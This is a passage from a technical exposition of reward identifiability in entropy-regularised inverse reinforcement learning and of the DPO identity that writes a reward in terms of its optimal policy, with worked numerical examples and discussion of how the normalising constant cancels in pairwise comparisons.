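which depends on the states that a policy visits. With γ′ = 0.1 in the example, the log-policy reward makes always going worth −0.22 and always staying −1.79. The deferred reward makes them −2.00 and −1.79, so the ranking flips.

Changing the dynamics causes a similar failure, because the formula for r(s,a) contains the average of v over the old next states. Suppose a roadblock sends an agent that tries to go to state 2 back to state 1, but the immediate rewards don't change. Both actions now lead to the same state, so only their immediate rewards affect the choice. An agent with the log-policy reward still tries to go 80% of the time, but one with the deferred reward now does so σ(−2.02 + 1.61) = 40% of the time, even though the two behaved identically before the roadblock.

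This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' result that their shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. Their added reward depends on the state the agent reaches, so if a roadblock changes that state, the added reward changes too. In a reward written as r(s,a), the added reward has already been averaged over the outcomes in the original environment, so it stays the same when the roadblock appears.

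A major reason to recover a reward is to predict behaviour under new conditions. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns of behaviour estimated under one set of regulations will shift when the regulations change.

### Normalisations and restrictions

The usual normalisation in economics is the zero-reward reference action, a₀. Leaving a shop without buying anything might be a reasonable candidate. With λ = 1, Kang gives the recovery in three steps:

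1. Differences in log-probability give differences in Q, the relation that Hotz and Miller used.
2. For the reference action, Q(s,a₀) equals both V(s) + log π(a₀|s) and γ·E[V(s′)]. Equating them gives V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ·E[V(s′)], where s′ follows a₀. This is the Bellman equation of an agent that always takes a₀ and earns −log π(a₀|s), and it has a single solution.
3. The reward is then r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)].

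If staying is the reference action in state 1, step 2 gives V(1) = 1.61 + 0.9·V(1), so V(1) = 16.09. If the reward in state 2 is also zero, the reward for going must be −0.22 + 16.09 = 15.87. This reward is so large because an agent that stays can still collect it one step later. Waiting reduces the value of state 1 by only a tenth, and that tenth has to account for the whole preference for going now.

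Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the reference action by assuming that, in each state s, the mean reward under a chosen reference policy ν is a known number g(s). If ν always takes the same action and g is zero, this is the same as using a reference action. If ν is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. The analyst could also estimate g from recorded rewards for actions chosen according to ν. To recover the reward, one computes the ordinary Q-function q of ν for the reward log π − g, subtracts the average of q under ν in each state, and adds g.

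We can instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the example, going and staying would then give the same immediate reward, so the preference for going must come entirely from the difference in future value: log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 0.9·[v(2) − v(1)], or v(2) − v(1) = 1.54. This fixes the reward up to a constant. The table compares the assumptions, with the constant set so that the reward in state 2 is zero. The rewards in every row produce the original 80–20 policy.

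| Assumption | Reward for going | Reward for staying | Reward in state 2 | Chance of trying to go after the roadblock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 everywhere (log π) | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 80% |
| v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 2 (deferred) | −2.02 | −1.61 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Staying earns 0 | 15.87 | 0 | 0 | Almost 100% |
| Going earns 0 | 0 | −1.59 | 0 | 83% |
| Rewards average 0 in each state | 1.44 | −1.44 | 0 | 95% |
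| Reward depends only on the state | −1.76 | −1.76 | 0 | 50% |

Kang calls the reference action a normalisation, not a restriction, because any policy fits some reward that assigns zero to that action. This is reasonable as long as the analyst only describes behaviour or compares policies in the original environment. Once the environment changes, as the last column shows, the choice of reference action becomes a factual claim about the agent, and the original behaviour provides no evidence for it. This also applies to rules that choose a reward on mathematical grounds, such as the least-squares criterion in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

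The assumption that rewards depend only on the state is restrictive, and behaviour can refute it. With 10 states and 5 actions, it imposes 40 equations on 10 unknown values, and for most policies these equations have no solution. Even when a solution exists, it may not be unique up to an added constant. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Uniqueness requires chains of these links to connect all the states. If the process alternates between, say, daytime and night-time states, no chain connects the two groups, and adding c to every daytime reward while subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward would not change the agent's behaviour. With random transitions, the reward is still unique up to a constant if each state offers enough actions with sufficiently different outcomes.

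Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on a state-only reward to separate the part that should transfer from the shaping part. Kang lists three other conditions for the method's original guarantee: deterministic dynamics, enough connections between states, and training that reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these four conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

### More than one environment

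Observers can avoid arbitrary normalisations if they see the same reward at work under different conditions. Suppose two agents share a reward but have discount factors γ and γ̃ or face different transition probabilities, and let π, π̃, v and ṽ be their policies and soft values. The formula for r must give the same answer for both, so

λ·log[π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)] = γ·E[v(s′)] − γ̃·Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] − v(s) + ṽ(s)

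for every state and action, where Ẽ averages over the second agent's transitions. With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 50 equations for 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then unique up to a constant, provided that the two settings are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in one environment and another potential in the other, neither of them trivial, turn the true reward into the same alternative.

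In the two-state example, watching the agent after the roadblock would be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The new frequency of going gives the difference between the two immediate rewards, and combining it with the old policy gives the rest. An agent with the same reward and a discount factor of zero would provide the same information.

Cao's team tested the idea on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the fitting procedure the exact optimal policy for γ = 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When the team added the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, the procedure recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. The procedure had exact policies in both cases, so lack of data cannot explain the earlier failure. In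 practice, policies are estimated, and if the two settings differ only slightly, small errors in the policies can become large errors in the reward. It is also hard to be sure that two people have the same reward, so following one person through a change of circumstances is safer, provided the change did not alter what they want.

Some environments are more informative about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same reward features and different layouts. A learner taught in one grid recovers a reward that works in both, but a learner taught only in the other is left with an ambiguity that can cause failures elsewhere. An application may also not need to identify the reward completely. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that linearly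 independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even when part of the reward remains unknown.

Observing an agent that faces a known deadline can substitute for observing it in a second environment. If the agent's reward stays the same over time but the task ends at a known step, its behaviour changes as the end approaches, because only the immediate reward and the known final payoff matter on the last step, while the future counts for more on earlier steps. Kuno Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that these changes can identify the reward up to a constant in deterministic problems, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. The agent must be able to reach every state by some common time, and its possible action sequences must differ enough in how long they keep it in each state.

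None of these methods determines the scale of the reward. Doubling r, v and λ together leaves the policy the same in every environment, so the scale and the temperature cannot be identified separately. With λ = 2, the log-policy rewards in the example would be −0.45 and −3.22. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. When a developer has trained the policy with a known β, the scale is also known. The discount factor usually has to be supplied separately too. If the agent does not discount exponentially, the ambiguity takes other forms, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) derives the counterparts of potential shaping for such agents.

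### Priors for rewards that change over time

A deadline no longer helps if the reward can change at every step, because each step then has its own value function, which adds more free numbers. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) used a 5 × 5 grid and a horizon of 50 steps, which leaves 25 × 50 = 1,250 free numbers. They looked for the simplest reward that would explain the policy, using two definitions of simple.

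A sparsity prior favours the reward that switches least often. A greedy algorithm can apply this prior by working backwards from the final step, extending each stretch of time for as long as a single reward can explain the policy before starting a new one. It provably finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. In tests on ten random reward sequences with five switches each, it found all the switches when given the exact policy, but needed 8 million trajectories to do so from recorded behaviour. It found an average of 3.5 switches with 1 million trajectories and only 1.1 with 200,000. Errors in the estimated policy allow explanations with fewer switches, so with little data the method misses real changes in the reward.

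Under a rank prior, the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few fixed features, such as being at home or near water, with weights that drift over time. Both the features and the weights are unknown. Shehab and colleagues put the rewards into a matrix with one column per time step and look for the matrix of lowest rank that fits the policy. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which makes the problem convex.

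They then moved the learned rewards to a grid with added barriers and measured how well the resulting policies predicted an agent with the true reward. The average log-likelihood was −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed reward scored −1.324, and an earlier method for drifting rewards scored −1.355. Both did worse than reusing the old policy unchanged, which scored −1.285. In a grid with sticky cells, the rank method again came closest to the true reward, with −1.244 against −1.222. In these tests, the method received the exact policy from the original grid, and the true reward was a combination of two features. If the true reward had lacked that structure, the method would still have found a low-rank reward consistent with the policy, but there would be no reason to expect that reward to transfer.

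## The identity that writes a reward in terms of its optimal policy

When a language model's whole response is treated as a single action, no state follows it, so differences in probability between responses cannot come from future value. The policy then determines the rewards for responses to each prompt up to an additive constant for that prompt. Solving the regularised problem for its optimal policy identifies this constant.

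### The optimal policy

Each prompt has its own set of probabilities, so we can solve the problem one prompt at a time. For a fixed prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the task is to maximise

Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

over probabilities that add to one. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, solve a problem of this form with a Lagrange multiplier α for the sum-to-one constraint. Adding α·(1 − Σ_y π(y)) to the objective and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

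r(y) − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β − α = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(−1 − α/β). The last factor is the same for every response, and the probabilities add to one only if it equals 1/Z. So the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this is the only maximum. The derivative condition requires the reward of a response minus its own share of the penalty to be the same for all responses. If this difference were larger for one response than for another, moving some probability to the first would raise the objective, and the first response's penalty would grow until the two differences were equal.

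Rafailov and colleagues use a different derivation, which needs no calculus. Since r(y) = β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

The sum on the right would be a KL divergence if the denominators added to one, but they add to Z. Dividing them by Z and correcting for the division gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

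The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also concludes from this equation that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*).

As an example, take β = 1 and a prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref·exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
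| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 3.776 | 1 | |

The best achievable value of the objective is log 3.776 = 1.329. A policy that always answers B earns a reward of 2 but has a KL divergence of log(1/0.3) = 1.204 from the reference policy, so its objective value is 0.796. The shortfall of 0.533 equals the KL divergence of the always-B policy from π*, which is −log 0.587.

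### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the closed form gives log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Rearranged, this is the policy-to-reward identity:

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

In the example, each log-ratio equals the reward minus 1.329. Training therefore raises the probability of a response only if its reward exceeds β·log Z. Response A loses probability because B's reward raises this threshold to 1.329, even though A is better than C and only slightly worse than the reference policy's average of 1.1.

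Adding 5 to every reward multiplies each term in the sum for Z by e⁵ ≈ 148.4, so Z rises to 560.4 and log Z to 6.329. The same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of the formula for π* and cancels, so the optimal policy and the log-ratios don't change. Someone who has both policies and knows β can work out that B is worth 1 more than A, and A 1 more than C, but cannot tell whether A is worth 1 or 6. Knowing one reward for the prompt would determine the other two. If C is worth 0, then β·log Z must be 1.329, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 2.

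### Earlier uses in control and policy search

The closed form is much older than language-model training. In 2006, Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, studied a controller that can choose the probabilities of the next state directly, and that incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence from what the system would do if left alone. If p(j|i) is the uncontrolled probability of moving from state i to state j, and v(j) is the lowest expected cost from j onwards, the optimal probabilities are

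p(j|i)·exp(−v(j)) / Σ_k p(k|i)·exp(−v(k)).

The uncontrolled system corresponds to π_ref, and the minus sign appears because the controller minimises costs. Todorov was interested in computation. The usual equation for v contains a minimum over all possible controls. Substituting the closed form removes the minimum and makes the equation linear in exp(−v), so standard linear algebra can solve it. The neuroscience paper *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* later adopted this solution with a "default policy" as the reference.

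Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, used the formula in reverse to infer costs from behaviour. They assumed that the observer knows the uncontrolled dynamics and sees a sample of the controlled transitions. Fitting v to those transitions by maximum likelihood is a convex problem, and an explicit formula then gives the cost of each state, so the method never solves the forward problem. In this setting, where the unknown cost depends only on the state, the policy determines both the cost and the value function. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case with uniform uncontrolled dynamics. On grid worlds, it gave the same answer as their method but took about 20 times as long. The grid worlds were ordinary decision problems that only approximately fit the assumptions, and the inferred policy had a cost 6% above the optimum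 on a small grid and 0.3% above it on a large one.

In policy search, which improves a policy step by step from collected experience, the reference is usually the policy that produced the data. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) set a hard limit on the KL divergence of each update instead of a fixed penalty weight. The temperature is then the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, and the algorithm computes it from the data. They also wrote the update in log form, where the new log-probability of an action is the old one, plus an error term divided by the temperature, minus a baseline that depends only on the state. The error term measures how much better the action turned out than the state's estimated value, so it plays the role of the reward, and the baseline is log Z.

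Peng and colleagues used the closed form as a target for supervised learning. Their algorithm raises the log-probability of recorded actions, weighting each by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the return from the action minus the average return from that state. The weights omit the factor 1/Z(s), which changes only how much each state counts in the fit, so the omission does not affect a policy flexible enough to match the target in every state.

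The identity also predates DPO. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived the formula that Cao and colleagues later used to recover a reward from a policy and its soft values. Their algorithm trains a policy and a value function together by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the formula. *Trust-PCL* (2017) added a penalty for departing from a prior policy. When there is no next state and no separate entropy bonus, its equation is exactly the policy-to-reward identity. Both methods learn a policy from rewards that the environment must supply. Rafailov and colleagues applied the same equation to the case where the reward is unknown and the only evidence about it is a set of comparisons.

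### What the normalising constant measures

At the optimum, the term β·KL(π ‖ π*) vanishes, and the objective equals β·log Z(x). This is the soft value V(x), the largest average reward minus penalty that any policy can achieve on the prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write the partition function as exp(V(x)/β) for this reason, and point out that V is the convex conjugate of the KL penalty, meaning the function that maps a set of rewards to this maximum. The derivative of V with respect to the reward of one response is the optimal probability of that response. In the example, raising the reward of B by 0.01 would raise V by about 0.0059, because the optimal policy chooses B 59% of the time.

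The soft value always lies between the average reward under π_ref and the highest available reward. For the three responses, the average is 1.1 and the maximum is 2, and the soft value is 1.88 when β = 0.1, 1.33 when β = 1 and 1.12 when β = 10.

Z is also an average over responses from the reference policy, E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Statisticians know the function M(t) = E_ref[exp(t·r)] as the moment generating function of the reward, because its derivatives at t = 0 give the mean, the mean square and so on. The partition function is M(1/β), so it depends on the whole distribution of rewards under π_ref. When β is large,

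β·log Z ≈ E_ref[r] + Var_ref[r]/(2β).

With the example's variance of 0.49 and β = 10, the approximation gives 1.1245, while the exact value is 1.1244. Two prompts with the same average reward will therefore have different constants if response quality varies more on one of them.

When β is small, the best responses dominate the average. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward 2 points higher than another gets e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the weight. A small sample from π_ref can easily miss the response that accounts for nearly all of Z. This is one reason Z is hard to estimate for a language model, where the reference policy may produce an excellent answer only once in many thousands of attempts.

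*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the moment generating function to limit how much reward a policy can gain for a given divergence. Suppose that rewards under π_ref have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that β·log Z ≤ E_ref[r] + σ²/(2β) for every β. No policy can beat β·log Z, so every policy satisfies

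E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + σ²/(2β).

The left-hand side does not contain β, so we can choose the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ²·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

Doubling this ceiling requires four times the KL divergence from the reference. Rewards between 0 and 2, as in the example, satisfy the condition with σ = 1. The optimal policy there has a KL divergence of 0.205 from the reference, so its gain can be at most 0.64, and its actual gain is 0.43.

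The constant can also be written without any exponentials. Averaging both sides of the identity over responses from π_ref turns the log-ratio into a negative KL divergence, and rearranging gives

β·log Z(x) = E_ref[r] + β·KL(π_ref ‖ π*).

The reference policy comes first in this divergence but second in the training penalty. For the three responses, the formula gives 1.1 + 0.229 = 1.329. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its score on the objective is its average reward of 1.1, and the KL term is the most that training can add to that score. Averaging the identity over π* instead gives β·log Z = E_π*[r] − β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which is 1.534 − 0.205 = 1.329.

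*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the formula in which π_ref comes first to avoid computing Z during training. The method replaces the unknown π* with the current policy. The resulting estimate is wrong at the start but becomes exact if training reaches π*.

### Equivalence classes of rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards form a class. For a single prompt with three responses, the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (6, 7, 5) are in the same class because they differ by 5 for every response, but (2, 4, 0) is not in that class.

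Their Lemma 1 shows that equivalent rewards predict the same human choices under the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models, which depend only on reward differences. Lemma 2 shows that equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy, for the reason we saw when we added 5 to each reward.

The converses hold too. If two rewards share an optimal policy for the same β and π_ref, the identity shows that they differ by β·log Z − β·log Z′, which depends only on x. If they predict the same Bradley–Terry probability for every pair of responses to the same prompt, their reward differences must match for every pair, so again they differ only by a function of x. Complete comparison data or the optimal policy would therefore determine a reward's class, but not which reward in the class it is. In multi-step problems, equivalence is looser, because shaping can also change the reward differences between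 actions in a state.

By Theorem 1, every class contains a reward of the form β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π. To find it, take any reward r in the class and subtract β·log Z(x). The result is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. By the identity, the result equals β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the implicit reward of the optimal policy.

Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities sum to one over y, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

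The implicit reward is the member of its class for which Z(x) = 1:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

The implicit reward's soft value is therefore zero on every prompt. In the example, the implicit reward is −0.329 for A, 0.671 for B and −1.329 for C. Another common convention instead shifts rewards so that their average is zero. The implicit reward's average under π_ref is −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which is −0.229 here and is negative whenever π* differs from π_ref.

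For preference learning, the theorem means that training a policy through its implicit reward does not restrict the choice patterns that Bradley–Terry can express. A separate reward model can represent more functions, but the extra ones differ only by a constant added for each prompt. Without that constant, an implicit reward can rank responses to one prompt but cannot be used to tell which of two prompts the model answers better. Suppose two prompts have the same reference probabilities, and the responses to the first are worth (1, 2, 0) and those to the second (6, 7, 5). Every response to the second prompt is better than every response to the first, but their implicit rewards are identical.

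### When the identity is exact

The proofs assume β is greater than zero. Without a penalty, the best policy in the example would always answer B, whether B were worth 2 or 200, so it would reveal only which response is best. An observer also has to know β to recover the scale of the rewards.

The reference policy must also give every response a positive probability. If π_ref(C) were zero, the infinite penalty would force the optimal policy to give C zero probability too. The log-ratio for C would then be the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined, and C's reward could be 100 without affecting the policy. Language models normally compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, but generation software often cuts off the least likely tokens. If the reference policy includes this cut-off, the identity holds only for the responses that remain possible.

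Z must also be finite, a condition that *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states explicitly. This always holds when there are finitely many responses. Zhang guarantees it by assuming a finite vocabulary, a maximum length and bounded rewards. Without such limits, Z can be infinite. Suppose the reference policy generates n words with probability 1/2ⁿ and the reward is n. At β = 1, the terms of Z are (e/2)ⁿ, which grow with n, so the sum diverges. A policy that always generates n words scores n − n·log 2 ≈ 0.31n on the objective. This score increases without limit as n grows, so no optimal policy exists. At β = 2, the terms shrink geometrically, so the sum converges and the closed form applies again.

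Both derivations also treat the probability of each response to each prompt as a separate quantity that can take any value. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume a general non-parametric policy class. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the best policy it can represent may differ from π*, and the identity need not hold for that policy and the original reward.

Even a policy class that contains π* is not enough if training stops before reaching π*. Any policy π that gives every response a positive probability is exactly optimal for its implicit reward, β·log[π/π_ref]. The identity therefore always holds for some reward, but this may not be the one the developers meant to optimise. For each response, the implicit reward of π differs from that of π* by β·log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)].

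This error can be large even when the policy is nearly optimal. Suppose training in the example reduces C to a tenth of its optimal probability, from 0.053 to 0.0053, and the lost probability goes to A and B in proportion to their existing probabilities. The objective falls by only 0.037, from 1.329 to 1.292, but the implicit reward of B now exceeds that of C by 4.35 instead of 2. The shortfall in the objective, β·KL(π ‖ π*), weights each error by how often the policy gives the response, so errors on rare responses barely lower the objective but still distort the recovered reward.

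## Why the normalising constant cancels in comparisons

The term β·log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Bradley–Terry choice probabilities depend only on this difference, so they can be calculated without computing Z(x).

### From the identity to the DPO loss

Write ρ(y) for the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Taking exponentials of both sides of the policy-to-reward identity gives exp(r(x,y)) = Z(x)^β·ρ(y)^β. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

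P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

= Z(x)^β·ρ(y₁)^β / [Z(x)^β·ρ(y₁)^β + Z(x)^β·ρ(y₂)^β]

= ρ(y₁)^β / [ρ(y₁)^β + ρ(y₂)^β]

= σ(β·log ρ(y₁) − β·log ρ(y₂)).

The third line follows from dividing the numerator and denominator by Z(x)^β, and the fourth from dividing them by ρ(y₁)^β.

In the three-response example, B has a reward of 2 and A a reward of 1, so the probability of preferring B to A is σ(2 − 1) = 0.731. The log-ratios are 0.671 for B and −0.329 for A. Their difference is also 1, so we can calculate the same probability from them without using Z = 3.776.

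In practice π* is unknown. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy π_θ in its place and choose the parameters θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over pairs with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l:

L = −log σ( β·log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward of π_θ in place of the separate reward model. The second stage is unnecessary because π_θ is already the optimal policy for its own implicit reward.

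Each pair of responses requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each policy. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that this cuts peak memory by about half. Ideally, the responses in the dataset come from π_ref. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov et al. train a substitute on the preferred responses.

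Rankings work the same way. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of the order y₁, y₂, …, y_K is a product with one factor for each place:

exp(r(x,y_k)) / [exp(r(x,y_k)) + exp(r(x,y_{k+1})) + … + exp(r(x,y_K))].

Every exponential contains the factor Z(x)^β, so this factor cancels in the fraction for each place in the ranking. This leaves the same expression with ρ(y)^β instead of exp(r(x,y)). For the order B, A, C in the example, the ratios are 1.957, 0.720 and 0.265. B comes first with probability 1.957/2.942 = 0.665, and A then beats C with probability 0.720/0.985 = 0.731. The probability of the full order is the product, 0.486, the same as when calculated from the rewards. The negative logarithm of this product is the DPO loss for rankings.

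### Cancellation as conditioning

Computing the probability of one response among all possible responses requires the partition function. A comparison requires only the probability that someone picks the first response, given that they pick one of the two.

Suppose a labeller chooses among A, B and C with probabilities proportional to exp(r). The exponentials add up to 11.1, so the labeller picks A 24.5% of the time, B 66.5% and C 9.0%. If we discard the times the labeller picks C, B accounts for 66.5/91.0 = 73.1% of the rest. Both 66.5 and 91.0 were calculated by dividing by 11.1, the normalising constant, so it cancels in their ratio.

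The optimal policy has the same property:

π*(B|x)/π*(A|x) = [π_ref(B|x)/π_ref(A|x)]·exp((r(x,B) − r(x,A))/β).

The odds of B against A are 0.6 under the reference policy and 1.63 under the optimal one. They increase by a factor of e because B's reward is 1 higher than A's. C's reward doesn't affect these odds. If it rose from 0 to 10, Z would rise from 3.8 to about 4,409 and the optimal policy would almost never choose A or B, but the odds of B against A would still be 1.63.

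Odds like these determine the whole policy. If B is 1.63 times as probable as A and C is 0.147 times as probable as A, then A must have probability 1/(1 + 1.63 + 0.147) = 0.36 for the three to add to one. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by treating preference learning as matching such ratios to those of the target policy, and derives a family of losses that includes DPO as a special case. In the paper's experiments, losses from this family improved on DPO in both win rate and output diversity.

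A single demonstration offers no second response to condition on, so log Z stays in its likelihood.

This convenience requires an assumption about people, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the odds between A and B cannot depend on what else is available. But if C were a near-copy of B, adding it would probably take choices from B and hardly any from A, which would change those odds.

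### The gradient and its weight

Write u for the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so that the loss is −log σ(u). Its derivative with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u). The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of u involves only the trained policy:

∇u = β·[∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −β·σ(−u)·[∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

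(The appendix to the DPO paper gives the weight as σ(u), but the version in the main text is correct.) Each training step moves against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so the loss can improve even while both probabilities fall.

The weight σ(−u) is the probability, under the current implicit reward, of the choice the labeller did not make. Training normally starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so every log-ratio is zero, every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Later, a pair with u = 2 has a weight of 0.12, while a pair in the wrong order with u = −2 has a weight of 0.88. With β = 0.1, reaching u = 2 takes a difference of 20 between the log-ratios. Long responses can reach this through small changes per token, since 0.2 per token over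 100 tokens adds up to 20.

Without the weight, training would keep lowering the probability of rejected responses, however low it already was. Rafailov's team tried this as a baseline, and on summarisation it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose labellers prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, and let u be B's implicit reward minus A's. The pairs that B wins push u up with weight 1 − σ(u), and the pairs that A wins push it down with weight σ(u). On average, the net push is proportional to

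0.731·(1 − σ(u)) − 0.269·σ(u) = 0.731 − σ(u),

the observed frequency minus the predicted one. It is 0.231 at the start and zero when u = 1, which is the true reward difference. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning stops at a similar match, but its average runs over all trajectories, while this one involves only two responses.

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the normalising constant makes learning noisier but does not change the best policy. A basic policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Adding 100 points to every reward therefore gives every sampled response a large extra upward push, and these pushes cancel only on average over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues explain that practitioners reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline that roughly estimates the normalising term, either a learned value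 function or the reward of a human-written response, whereas DPO needs no baseline.

### When the cancellation holds

Both responses must answer the same prompt. For responses to two prompts x and x′, the reward difference is

r(x,y) − r(x′,y′) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β·log[π*(y′|x′)/π_ref(y′|x′)] + β·[log Z(x) − log Z(x′)].

The two prompts from the previous section have the same reference probabilities, β = 1, and rewards of (1, 2, 0) and (6, 7, 5) for A, B and C. The best response to the first prompt has a reward of 2 and the worst response to the second has a reward of 5, so Bradley–Terry predicts that people prefer the second prompt's response with probability σ(3) = 0.953. The implicit rewards of these responses are 0.671 and −1.329, which would give σ(−2) = 0.119. The two reward gaps, 3 and −2, differ by 5, which is the difference between the constants, 6.329 and 1.329. Comparisons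 between conversations that began with different questions therefore can't be used directly in the DPO loss.

The loss must also depend on the rewards only through their difference. This condition fails if labellers comparing A and B may also answer "neither is acceptable", and that option behaves like a third response with a fixed reward of 0. With rewards of 1 and 2, labellers reject both responses 9% of the time. With rewards of 6 and 7, they do so less than 0.1% of the time. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, and its implicit rewards would predict a rejection rate of 27%. Ratings of single responses have the same problem because they depend on the level of a reward.

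Finally, the two log-ratios must use the same reference policy and the same β. In the three-response example, β·log Z is 1.33 at β = 1 and 1.88 at β = 0.1, so comparing implicit rewards from policies trained at these two strengths would leave a difference of 0.55 between the normalising terms. Different prompts can have different values of β or different reference policies, as long as the two responses in each pair share them. SimPO, one of the variants of DPO that Lambert describes, drops the reference policy and multiplies each log-probability by β divided by the length of the response. Responses of different lengths then have different effective values of β, so SimPO's reward is not the implicit reward of the KL-regularised problem. SimPO may still train good models, but the derivation above does not support it.

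These conditions apply to whole responses. Once two responses to the same prompt diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so showing that the constants cancel token by token requires a separate argument.

### Other losses on the same difference

Nothing in the cancellation depends on the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from any loss f that a developer might use to fit a reward model to comparisons, as long as it has the form f(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Replacing the reward difference with the difference between implicit rewards, u, gives a loss f(u) on the policy. They prove that the policy that minimises f(u) over all policies is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward that minimises f in the first form. Three existing methods fit this recipe:

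- DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)).
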